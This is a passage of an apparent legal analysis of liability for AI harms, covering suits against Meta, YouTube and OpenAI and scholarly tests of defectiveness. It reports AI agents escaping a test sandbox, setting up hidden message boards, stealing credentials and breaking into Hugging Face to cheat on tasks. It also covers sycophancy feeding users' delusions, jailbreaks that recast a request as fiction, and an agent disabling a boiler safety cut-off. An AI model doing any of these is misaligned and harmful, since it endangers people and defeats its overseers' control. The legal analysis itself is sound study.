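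A case about social media has gone further, to a jury verdict. A 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. sued Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles, saying she had used their platforms compulsively since she was six. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) lists the features she blamed: infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay, algorithmic recommendations and beauty filters. In March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages.

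The trial court threw out all four product liability claims because it regarded Instagram and YouTube as services, so the jury never considered whether either platform was a defective product. SCOCAblog quotes the court as saying that applying product liability would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole".

The questions the jury answered nevertheless resembled those in a design and warning case. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) starts with whether Meta was negligent in the "design or operation" of Instagram and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five questions concern warnings: whether Meta knew or should have known of a danger to minors, whether users would have failed to realize it, whether Meta failed to warn them adequately, whether a reasonable "platform designer or operator" would have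 given an adequate warning, and whether the failure to warn contributed to the harm. The jury answered yes to all seven. The *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) also starts with design or operation.

The word "operation" matters for behavior that appears after release. K.G.M. used the platforms for years, and the jury could consider how Meta had run Instagram all along, without having to pick a date of sale or treat one version as the product. A negligence claim against the developer of a hosted model could avoid the dispute over distribution dates in the same way.

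A verdict is better evidence than a complaint or a ruling on a complaint, because the jurors heard both sides. Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* reports that the trial lasted almost seven weeks and that jurors split 10–2 on the negligence questions. Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) explains that nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim. Both companies said they would explore their legal options, including appeals. The verdict concerns features that engineers built on purpose, and jurors might find it harder to call a developer negligent over a tendency that emerged in training and that nobody at the company wanted.

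### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old student in California, died by suicide in 2025. His family sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. According to Mondaq, they allege, among other failures, that ChatGPT did not disengage from dangerous conversations and that a design meant to keep users engaged conflicted with the company's safety protocols.

Seven more suits followed in November, as Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, describe. The plaintiffs in those suits asked the courts to manage them together with *Raine*. Their memorandum, filed with San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the design features that allegedly made users dependent on ChatGPT:

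- a persistent memory that stored intimate personal details
- human mannerisms that suggested empathy
- "heightened sycophancy", meaning a tendency to mirror and affirm the user's emotions
- a tendency to keep conversations going
- availability at any hour, which could displace human relationships

OpenAI chose most of these features, and they worked as intended. The plaintiffs object to what the features do together to a vulnerable person over weeks or months. Under California's risk-benefit test, each feature has obvious benefits, since people like a chatbot that remembers them and is pleasant to talk to. The plaintiffs will have to show at what point warmth or memory becomes harmful, and that OpenAI could have offered a helpful amount without reaching that point.

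OpenAI answered the Raine family's complaint in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused his death. It also said Raine had told the chatbot about having recurring suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI also blamed Raine's misuse of ChatGPT.

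The hundred referrals help both sides. They show that a safeguard existed and often worked, but they also suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly detected signs of danger while the conversations continued, which supports the claim that it should have disengaged. The earlier suicidal thoughts make causation harder to prove but do not rule it out, because California's instruction only requires the design to be a substantial factor. The misuse defense looks weaker, because any developer can foresee that a distressed teenager might talk to a chatbot about suicide, even if the terms of use forbid it.

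No jury has tested these arguments, unlike K.G.M.'s. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request to coordinate 12 cases, including *Raine*. OpenAI supported the request and the Raine family opposed it. The order paused all the cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until a new trial judge took charge. Mondaq noted in 2026 that the court in *Raine* had not resolved duty, defect or causation.

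In October 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted four new private suits in San Francisco that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to join the group. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental health problems. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI could not point to earlier risk factors as it did in *Raine*.

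Plaintiffs' lawyers have prepared in case a judge calls ChatGPT a service. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) brings its design and warning claims under both strict liability and negligence. If the judge rules as the court in *K.G.M.* did, the negligence claims can still go to a jury.

### An update that changed the model's manner

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon noticed that it flattered and agreed with them much more than before. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later and acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not caught the problem.

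Somebody harmed in those few days would have an unusually good basis for a design claim in the update. OpenAI made the change itself, so it could not blame a customer for altering the model. The previous version of GPT-4o would serve as the reasonable alternative design, since it had been in use the week before and so was plainly feasible and would have cost nothing more to develop. The plaintiff would still have to show that the added flattery made a difference, perhaps by giving both versions the same messages many times.

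Few plaintiffs can rely on such a narrow window. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update, so his family has to show that GPT-4o was already dangerous. Someone harmed in the summer of 2025 would have to show that the model was still too agreeable after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. The episode could still help such plaintiffs as evidence that OpenAI could change how agreeable the model was within days once it decided to.

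The suits focus on a larger change, the release of GPT-4o itself. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after its upgrade to GPT-4o. A person who had started with an earlier model would have been using a different one after the upgrade, under the same name and in the same chat window.

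Treating GPT-4o as the product solves much of the timing problem for these plaintiffs. They can argue that OpenAI distributed a new, defective product on the day of the upgrade, rather than that a safe product became defective after its sale. According to the coordination memorandum, all the original cases involve the same version of ChatGPT. This approach works well for a new model with a new name, but it is less clear how a court would treat the dozens of smaller adjustments a developer makes between such releases, especially if no single adjustment did much harm.

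### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

A model's behavior can also change during a single conversation. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. The model's weights stay the same, but each reply also depends on the conversation so far, and hundreds of friendly messages can lead the model away from the answer its safety training would otherwise produce. Memory of earlier conversations may add to the effect.

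The user brings about this unguarded behavior just by continuing to talk, not by tricking the model. Continuing to talk is ordinary use and, according to the plaintiffs, what OpenAI designed ChatGPT to encourage. The tendency was also present in the model at release, although it appears only in long conversations, so the rule that a defect must exist at the time of sale should not be an obstacle. A developer that tested its model only on single questions would probably have missed the problem. After August 2025, no developer could easily say that the risk was unforeseeable.

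Experts could test for this defect with the logs of a real case. In a hypothetical test, they send the user's last message to the same version of the model 100 times without the earlier conversation, and it responds safely 98 times. They then send it 100 times with the whole conversation included, and the model responds safely 60 times. The history would have raised the failure rate from 2% to 40%. If a competitor's model responded safely 95 times out of 100 with the same history, the experts would also have evidence that a safer design was possible.

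One alternative is a separate program that checks recent messages independently of the rest of the conversation. Another is to limit the model's memory, or to have it end a dangerous conversation and direct the user to a person who can help. Each has drawbacks. For example, a chatbot that suddenly stops responding to someone in distress may make things worse, and a developer could reasonably argue that continuing to talk while repeating a helpline number is safer. Juries will need evidence on this point from psychologists as well as engineers.

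### When the victim is someone else

Several suits concern people who, like the bystander in Case C, were hurt by a chatbot's user. The widow of a man killed in the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 has sued OpenAI in federal court. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack.

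The argument about warnings is strong if it refers to product warnings, which would have gone to the gunman. The argument about knowledge is less convincing against a design claim. A carmaker can be liable for bad brakes without knowing who will crash, and OpenAI knew in general that some people would ask ChatGPT for help with violence. But the widow would have to show that a better safeguard would have stopped this attack, and a judge could still decide that the gunman's crime was the only legal cause of the harm.

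That last point is less settled when a chatbot allegedly helped create the wish to do harm. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Plaintiffs in two suits allege that ChatGPT contributed by feeding his delusions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a state case over the killing and a federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, over the suicide. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes similar allegations that ChatGPT fueled a North Carolina woman's delusions and then drew up a plan for murdering her husband. If the plaintiffs can prove that the chatbot shaped the user's beliefs, the crime looks less like an independent decision than the World Trade Center bombing did, since the fertilizer used in that attack did not give the bombers their motive.

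In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss *Lyons*. The plaintiff's law firm, Hagens Berman, announces this as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", which could mislead readers because OpenAI's motion argued only that the federal court should give way to the state case. Seeborg refused because he doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News, which quotes him. The ruling has no bearing on whether ChatGPT was defective.

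A third case concerns OpenAI's control over its users' accounts. A woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had fueled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Edelson's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) pleads design and warning claims as well as negligent entrustment, which means giving a dangerous thing to someone the giver knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. Days after the suit was filed, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

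This emergency order shows how a hosted model differs from the goods in the older cases, although such an order does not decide whether a product is defective. OpenAI had already suspended the user's account and only had to keep it suspended, whereas no court could have ordered the fertilizer companies to take back what they had sold to one customer. Negligent entrustment may also fit such facts better than product liability, because the complaint is less about how the chatbot works than about who was allowed to use it and what OpenAI knew about that user.

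### Suits by states

State attorneys general, the states' chief lawyers, have started to sue as well. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on June 1, 2026. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's complaint also seeks to hold Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, personally liable. The Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies. Eight more states filed coordinated but separate suits on October 14, so courts in nine states may answer many of the same questions differently.

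Bernard and Hendrix find that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. The states say that some of ChatGPT's guardrails are easy to get around and that some of its models manipulate users through flattery. They also cite cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including the attack on Hugging Face. Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. The complaints cover much of the behavior that is hard to classify as a defect.

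A state that sues over misleading claims does not have to prove a design defect or trace one person's injury to one answer. The day before the *K.G.M.* verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for consumer-protection violations. Crowell & Moring note that this was the maximum of $5,000 per violation, or 75,000 violations. Penalties on that scale could influence developers more than a single injury verdict. But they punish a company for delivering less than it promised. A developer that had accurately described a weak safeguard would therefore have a good defense, even if the safeguard later failed and someone was hurt.

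## Arguments for judging a model by how it performs

The states that sued OpenAI over misleading claims are comparing what the company promised with what its models did. Several scholars want courts to make a similar comparison in injury cases. They would look for a defect in a model's behavior rather than in its design, partly because a trained model has no written design that a jury could read. American law already has a similar rule for products that fail without a clear explanation.

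### Inferring a defect from an accident

Section 3 of the 1998 Restatement, which lawyers call the malfunction rule, lets a jury infer that a product was defective when sold even if nobody can name the defect. The accident must be "of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect" and must not be due solely to other causes, such as a bad repair.

The rule grew out of negligence law. In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man walking past. The court let the jury infer carelessness, partly because the man had no way to find out why the barrel fell.

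American courts disagree about whether the rule applies when the product survives the accident. In the Third Circuit's *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (2026), Millentine Coates said that the airbags in her 2002 Ford Explorer went off for no reason in 2016, and that she then lost control and hit a hillside. Her experts could examine the car and the module that controls its airbags, but nobody did the internal inspection that one of them recommended. The court held that she could not use section 3 because the car was still available to inspect. It also found her evidence too weak, since the car was 14 years old and had been through three owners and several accidents and repairs. Some other courts have applied the rule to products that survived, though usually without much discussion.

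Someone injured by an AI model would find parts of this easier. A car's age matters because parts wear out and mechanics make mistakes. A model's weights do not wear out, so if no one has altered the model, any dangerous tendency it has was there at release. The Third Circuit was also cautious because a manufacturer has usually given up control of its product by the time of the accident, so something else may have caused the accident. That reason is much weaker for a hosted model, which the developer still controls.

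The court's point about inspection could weaken the claims of people injured by open-weight models. Anyone can download and examine such a model, so a court that followed *Coates* might refuse to apply section 3, even though reading the weights is unlikely to reveal a defect. The injured person could still run the model many times and count its failures, and *Coates* suggests that anyone who can run such tests should. Section 3 fits better when a developer has deleted a hosted model, because the product is then unavailable through no fault of the injured person.

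The hardest condition to meet is that the accident must be of a kind that a defect ordinarily causes. A steering wheel that comes off in the driver's hands suggests a defect because sound steering wheels stay on. But even a well-designed chatbot sometimes gives a bad answer, so one bad answer is much weaker evidence of a defect. A court first has to decide what counts as a malfunction. According to *Restatement Third, Torts*, a law journal article on the 1998 text, consumer expectations come into play in these cases.

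### The "perfection tax"

Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, thinks the 1998 Restatement defines malfunctions in a way that goes wrong for AI. The ALI Adviser carries his summary of *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, an article from July 2026. His argument has five steps:

1. Lawyers widely assume that the drafters of section 402A, the older rule, were thinking of manufacturing defects.
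2. The drafters of the 1998 text relied on that assumption. They defined a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's design, and so from what its maker plainly intended. Since nearly all malfunctions of physical goods come from manufacturing defects, they defined malfunctions the same way.
3. This works for an airbag. The manufacturer intends it to inflate in response to certain physical triggers. If it does so and a passenger is still hurt, nothing has departed from the manufacturer's intention.
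4. Developers usually express AI safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every harm that the measure was meant to prevent therefore departs from the developer's intention and counts as a malfunction, however careful the design and however unavoidable the failure.
5. A developer then faces strict liability whenever a safeguard is less than perfect. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax", because it penalizes companies for measures that reduce harm.

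An invented example shows how the tax could discourage a useful filter. Without the filter, a chatbot injures ten people a year, each of whom loses $1 million. They have to prove a design defect, and three of them succeed. The filter costs $800,000 and prevents six of the injuries.

| | Injuries | Compensation | Cost of filter | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | $3,000,000 | $0 | $3,000,000 |
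| Filter, and every failure is a malfunction | 4 | $4,000,000 | $800,000 | $4,800,000 |
| Filter, and 30% of claims succeed as before | 4 | $1,200,000 | $800,000 | $2,000,000 |

The filter prevents $6 million of harm for $800,000, but if every failure counts as a malfunction, the developer saves $1.8 million by leaving it out. If people won more than 48% of their cases without the filter, the developer would pay more than $4.8 million and would do better to install it. Leaving out a cheap and effective filter is strong evidence of a design defect, so the tax should matter most where design claims are hard to prove.

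The tax also depends on courts accepting the fourth step, and they have good reasons not to. In the case about Ledesma's truck, the Texas Supreme Court asked whether a part deviated from Ford's specifications or planned output, not whether Ford had hoped the truck would be safe. A developer can also write specifications for a safeguard. If the target is to block 95% of a fixed set of attacks, a filter that blocks 95.6% is working as planned even when it misses one. Geistfeld's argument is strongest against developers that promise an outcome without stating a success rate.

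### What warned consumers would expect

Geistfeld proposes returning to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A. Building on work by Michael Green, he argues that the section rested on a "tort warranty", a promise of safe performance that the law imposes on the seller. The injured person needs no contract with the seller, and the seller cannot cancel the promise with a disclaimer. The seller breaks the promise if the product malfunctions in a way that frustrates consumers' expectations.

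Under this approach, a court would ask whether a safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning about its inherent dangers. Consumers who know that a filter sometimes fails do not expect it to catch everything, so a single failure is not automatically a malfunction.

Under this remedy, a developer could be liable even for unforeseeable behavior, because consumers who received no specific warning would still expect ordinary safety. For people injured by newly revealed behavior, this is an advantage over section 2(b). However, the remedy works only if consumers already have some expectation of how the product will behave. Most people expect a heating system not to scald them, but few have any idea how sixteen agents with a shared record will behave.

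Expectations can also fall for bad reasons. After a year of news reports about agents that cheat, customers may expect cheating, and it would not count as a defect under a test based on their actual beliefs. The European test is less vulnerable to this problem because it is based on the safety the public is entitled to expect.

In Case A, where an agent disables a boiler's safety cut-off, the result depends on whose expectations count. The firm that built the agent may have read in the model's documentation that agents sometimes remove obstacles to a target, but the resident has not read it and expects not to be scalded. If the court treats the model as a product for software firms, that warning may protect the model's developer. The firm's heating agent would still have malfunctioned, because nobody warned the resident.

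Case C is harder because the user who recast a forbidden request as a scene in a novel wanted the safeguard to fail, so its failure did not violate the user's expectations. The bystander had never used the chatbot, so a court would have to ask what the public expects of a chatbot that has just refused the same request. If the developer had warned that determined users sometimes get past its safeguards, it would have a good argument that the failure was not a malfunction, and the bystander would be left with an ordinary design claim.

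A developer might try to defeat the test with a warning that its model "may behave in unexpected and harmful ways". If that lowered every expectation, nothing the model did could be a malfunction. Geistfeld answers that a warning that covers everything is not "adequate", because it tells consumers very little, and that a danger the developer could cheaply remove is not "inherent" in the product. It would also be odd if a seller, who cannot disclaim the tort warranty, could do so by calling the disclaimer a warning.

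Courts could define an adequate warning more precisely by asking for figures. Suppose a developer states that about 2% of jailbreak attempts succeed, and tests after an injury find that 15% do. The safeguard has performed worse than an informed person would expect, and neither side has to explain why. If the tests find 2%, the developer has a strong defense against a malfunction claim. This would encourage developers to measure their safeguards before they advertise them, although bystanders would still bear the consequences of risks they never agreed to.

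Reviving a test based on consumer expectations will not be easy. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half of the states have eliminated or restricted the test for design defects, and that critics call it vague, outdated and open to misuse by juries. Geistfeld's version is narrower because it applies to malfunctions. Even Twerski and Henderson, who dislike the test, accept that expectations are a good guide when a product fails at its basic task. The difficulty will be deciding what a general-purpose model's basic task is.

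### Sharkey's products framework

Sharkey also wants courts to concentrate on the product, but relies less on consumer expectations. Sharkey argues that one advantage of product liability is that it focuses on defects in AI products "rather than on the often-opaque practices of AI developers". An injured person can show that a model fails too often without reconstructing years of decisions inside a company.

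Critics say that product liability cannot cope with technology that learns and interacts with its users. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, answers the objection about learning with the example of medicines. A new drug goes through three phases of clinical trials in the United States, yet doctors learn much more about it once a larger and more varied group of patients takes it. Lawsuits then help bring out evidence of new risks, which regulators can act on. Sharkey thinks lawsuits are especially useful while regulators know too little to write good rules, as when companies began using hydraulic fracturing to extract oil and gas.

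The comparison with drugs fits revealed behavior well, because a drug's chemistry and a model's weights both stay the same while knowledge of the drug's effects grows and customers find new things the model can do. It fits fine-tuning less well, because customers can turn a model into a different one and pass it on, which patients do not do with drugs.

Sharkey draws on *DeVries*, a case about Navy equipment that needed asbestos parts, to address the interaction between developers and users. The majority and the dissent both asked who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The majority thought the equipment's manufacturer would often be better placed to warn, while Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, thought the maker of the asbestos parts was. Sharkey would have courts ask the same question about developers and users, so they would not have to trace a harmful output to one or the other.

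As *DeVries* shows, judges who agree on the question can still disagree on the answer. In Case A, suppose the firm could lock the boiler's cut-off for $50, while the developer could train the model to leave safety devices alone for $200,000. The firm could prevent this one accident more cheaply. But if 10,000 firms build similar agents, their locks would cost $500,000 in total, and the developer's training would be cheaper, provided that it worked equally well. In Case C, the user could have prevented the injury most cheaply by not attacking anyone, so the approach is useful only if the court also asks which of the other parties could have prevented it.

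Sharkey takes a practical approach to whether AI is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, people became severely ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the book's ideas were not a product. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. An AI system has since put someone in the hospital by misidentifying a mushroom, and it is hard to say whether its answer is more like the guide or the chart. Sharkey would instead ask whether the company mass-produces the technology and exposes many people to harm. ChatGPT would count as a product under this test, but an agent fine-tuned for a single law firm might be closer to a service. The diet coach in Case B is also fine-tuned, but its maker offers the same app to everyone, so it looks like a product.

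Two other scholars prefer to start from negligence. One of them, Ryan Abbott, would hold a computer that does a person's job to the standard of a reasonable person, and worries that strict liability would discourage safer technology. Sharkey replies that most design cases already use a test close to negligence, and that product liability can encourage more safety than Abbott thinks. For example, consumers may come to expect self-driving cars to be far safer than human drivers, and a small design improvement can prevent many accidents across a large fleet.

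Bryan Choi objects that product liability treats an AI system as an object and plays down the people who developed it. Sharkey answers that developers' choices about hyperparameters (settings that control training), data cleaning and testing "could be cited in support of a products liability claim". The first two help determine the design, because different settings or data would have produced different weights. For example, a developer that filtered out material about biological weapons has made a different product from one that left it in. Testing doesn't change the weights unless someone acts on the results, so skipping it is better evidence that the developer was careless or should have known about a danger.

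Some scholars think this kind of evidence will rarely be enough. According to Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, they believe AI systems are so opaque that people will ordinarily be unable to prove negligence or a defect, so companies that sell AI should pay for all the injuries it causes. Geistfeld disagrees, as do Abraham and Sharkey, who argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that existing standards, including the one for defective design, can deal with the "black box" problem. Tests of failure rates support them to some extent, because an engineer can measure how much more often one model disables safety devices than another without being able to explain why.

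### Choosing what to compare a model with

A court can't learn much from a failure rate without something to compare it with. *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018) summarizes work by Gerhard Wagner, a German law professor, on the possible comparisons for self-driving cars. Wagner treats a defect in European law much as negligence law treats carelessness, by looking at the cost of precautions and the size and probability of the harm. The difficulty is that one algorithm determines how a whole fleet behaves.

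A court could ask whether a competent human driver would have avoided the accident. Wagner rejects this test because algorithms are better than people in many ways but still cause accidents that people would avoid. Suppose human drivers injure ten people per 100 million miles and a self-driving fleet injures four, all in situations that a person would have handled easily. The fleet would fail this test in all four cases, even though it had cut injuries by 60%.

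The other possibility is to compare the model with other models, but then only the best one would pass, which could be harsh. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Sol cheated only slightly more often than GPT-6.2 Astra, and it would make little sense to call Sol defective for that reason alone. A court could instead ask whether a model falls well short of what several competitors achieve. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard, which consists of defenses that other developers already use, is similar.

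Some scholars would judge the average performance of the whole system rather than the single failure that caused the injury. In *Product Liability for Defective AI*, Buiten (2023) argues that courts need to set an acceptable failure rate for autonomous systems and decide how closely users should monitor them. Buiten would use a risk-utility test based on the AI system's design.

A model can have a low overall failure rate and still be dangerous to a small group of users. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, of which 1,000 are with people in a mental health crisis, and it responds dangerously in 50 of those and in none of the others. Its overall failure rate is 0.005%, but its failure rate for people in crisis is 5%. A court should therefore compare models in the kind of situation that led to the injury. For *Raine*, that would mean long conversations with a distressed teenager rather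 than all uses of ChatGPT.

The human comparison still has some value. A competent building manager would not disable a boiler's cut-off to meet a fuel target. This is good evidence of what residents expect and of an error the firm should have guarded against, though it does not prove that the agent in Case A is worse than a manager overall.

European scholars were asking these questions well before chatbots became popular. In *How can Artificial Intelligence be Defective?*, Borghetti (2019) examined the meaning of a defect, in a book edited by Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer to which Wagner also contributed. Borghetti also co-wrote the European Law Institute's 2026 paper, which uses the public's legitimate safety expectations as the benchmark for defectiveness. Under that benchmark, a court can consider human performance, competing systems and failure rates as evidence without treating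 any of them as decisive. In Australia, Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems* that lawmakers should rebuild the test of defectiveness to suit AI.

### Errors that nobody can remove

Developers can object that all complex software contains errors and that training cannot make a model perfectly reliable. A test based on performance might therefore make every model defective. Carnat argues in *The Notion of Defectiveness Applied to Autonomous Vehicles* that the European test creates unreasonably high expectations for self-driving cars. Marchant (2020) expects a similar problem in the United States. Self-driving cars can avoid more collisions than people, so after almost any crash someone can argue that the car should have avoided it. Manufacturers' share of liability could rise even as accidents fall, and Marchant thinks jurors will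 be particularly harsh on unfamiliar AI technology.

Geistfeld and Buiten both respond to this objection by leaving some injuries uncompensated, Geistfeld through warnings and Buiten through an acceptable failure rate. Strict liability would instead make the developer pay and spread the cost over all its customers, as a bottling company does when a bottle explodes. In the earlier worked example, compensating everyone the missing filter would have protected would have cost 0.6 cents per conversation.

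That response is persuasive when a company charges its users, but less so when a developer gives its weights away and has no price to raise. Automatic compensation would also bring back the perfection tax if it applied only to developers with safeguards. A rule that made every commercial developer pay for the same kinds of injury would avoid this, but liability would no longer depend on finding a defect.

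The objection also assumes that an error in the model has to lead to an injury. In Case A, it may have been impossible to train the model never to interfere with a safety device, but a lock on the cut-off would have prevented the injury. Lerch suggests in *All Agents Created Equal?* that the law may hold software built on explicit rules to stricter safety standards than machine learning, which only approximates the right answer. That difference could reward a company for choosing the less predictable technology.

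## Arguments for judging the developer's conduct instead

A failure rate shows how a model behaves, but not what its developer did about it. Two models might fail equally often even if one developer tested for months and the other for a week. Ramakrishnan wants courts to judge mainly the developer's conduct, under negligence law, which already applies to AI developers whether or not a model is a product. Ramakrishnan accepts that product liability may be a useful addition for very bad behavior by a model, such as encouraging a user's suicide, but thinks it cannot replace negligence.

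### Weights that nobody designed

Ramakrishnan compares two California jury instructions. Under Instruction 1204, the jury weighs a product's design against a safer alternative. Under the general negligence instruction, the jury decides how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

Some complaints about AI fit Instruction 1204 well. A developer might write a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) that tells the model to please the user. If the model then agrees with a user's delusions, the plaintiff can point to the prompt and propose a better one. But training sets a model's weights by trial and error, so the model may have a harmful tendency that nobody chose or noticed. If the developer released the model after too little testing, the plaintiff's real complaint is about the testing, and asking about alternative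 designs addresses it only indirectly.

The argument has limits because developers choose the training data and method, and filtering dangerous material out of the data is an alternative design in any ordinary sense. Ramakrishnan's point is stronger when the failure was unrelated to how the developer made the model.

Suppose that in Case C, where a user tricks a chatbot into giving violent instructions, the developer has software that flags suspicious conversations for employees to read. The software flags this conversation immediately, but the team is so small that nobody reads it until after the attack. The model may be as safe as anyone could make it, and the software worked, but the developer may still have been careless in hiring too few people. The number of people it needs depends on how many alerts the software produces and how many of them are false, so it makes sense to judge the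 software and the staffing together, whereas a design claim covers only the software.

Bryan Choi, whose objection to product liability Sharkey has tried to answer, also prefers negligence. In his 2024 Lawfare article *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi argues that a focus on technology lets engineers "dissociate themselves from the harms they impose on others". If courts treat these engineers as ordinary employees, their employers share the liability and have good reason to insure against it.

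In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi considers holding AI developers to a professional standard like the one for doctors, whom courts generally judge by the accepted practice of their profession. This would work better once developers have an accepted practice. For now, each company largely decides for itself how much testing is enough, so a court that deferred to developers' current practice would let them set their own legal standard.

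Ramakrishnan accepts Sharkey's answer that evidence about testing and data can support a product liability claim, but expects jurors to give it the wrong weight when the judge asks them about a design. Plaintiffs can often add a negligence claim, but the jury hears both together, and losing on design can defeat the negligence claim too. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court reasoned that if the design of the Blazer was not defective, General Motors could not have been negligent in designing it. Ramakrishnan relies on court decisions, but experiments would be needed to measure how much the wording of an instruction affects jurors.

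### The buyer's expectations and the bystander's

Modern product liability began as protection for consumers, and Ramakrishnan thinks it still gives their point of view too much weight. *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) arose from the Oklahoma City bombing, in which the attackers used fertilizer. A federal appeals court rejected the design claim because the plaintiffs could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Under that test, the expectations of the people in the building did not count.

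Users and bystanders often want different things from an AI model. Training an open-weight model so that nobody can use it to start a pandemic would also make it less useful to biologists. A developer already has a financial reason to favor the biologists, who are its users, and a test based on user expectations would strengthen that reason. Under negligence law, a developer generally has to take care not to physically injure anyone it could foreseeably hurt, including bystanders.

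This criticism applies mainly to the American consumer expectations test. Under the risk-benefit test, a jury can count injuries to bystanders, although Ramakrishnan warns that courts sometimes let consumers' expectations influence that test too. The European test largely avoids the problem because it is based on what the public is entitled to expect.

### Harm without a sale

The 1998 Restatement applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. Ramakrishnan describes several ways in which a developer could cause harm without doing either:

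- It stores the weights carelessly, and an employee steals them.
- It sends a copy to a government laboratory for testing, and a foreign spy intercepts it.
- It gives a private copy to an outside tester without checking whether the tester is trustworthy.
- It publishes the weights without any commercial motive.
- It uses the model only inside the company, and the model harms someone outside.

Negligence can cover a developer's failure to secure a dangerous model. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), for example, Florida's Supreme Court recognized a duty to guard anthrax against thieves who might use it to kill someone. The weights of a model that could help design a biological weapon call for similar care.

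Private testing of models has already caused trouble. OpenAI reports that in July 2026 Irregular, a company that tests its models, told some of them to find hidden information in a simulated environment. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they could reach the public internet because Irregular had set up the environment incorrectly. If a model had injured somebody through that access, a court could have considered how carefully both companies had prepared the test.

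In Case B, where a diet company fine-tunes downloaded weights, the original developer might have published them only for research. An American user would then have to sue that developer for negligence, and the EU's open-source exemption would probably block a claim under the 2024 directive. Choi's separate paper, *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), is about such releases.

Courts could close this gap by treating every release as a distribution. Ramakrishnan points out that a hobbyist who put a free model into a free app could then also be liable for the model's defects, because product liability covers everyone in the chain of distribution.

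### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how a model can cause harm that product liability does not cover. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws and had tried to isolate them from the internet. The model mainly responsible for the attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

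| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| July 4–5 | Agents overloaded an internal software service, and OpenAI opened a security investigation |
| July 8 | With the service rebuilt, agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board |
| July 10–12 | Agents found exposed login credentials and broke into Hugging Face |
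| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| July 19–21 | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it disclosed its role |

The agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some agents searched other companies' systems for the answers, took some private data from Hugging Face and gained full control of one of its servers. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

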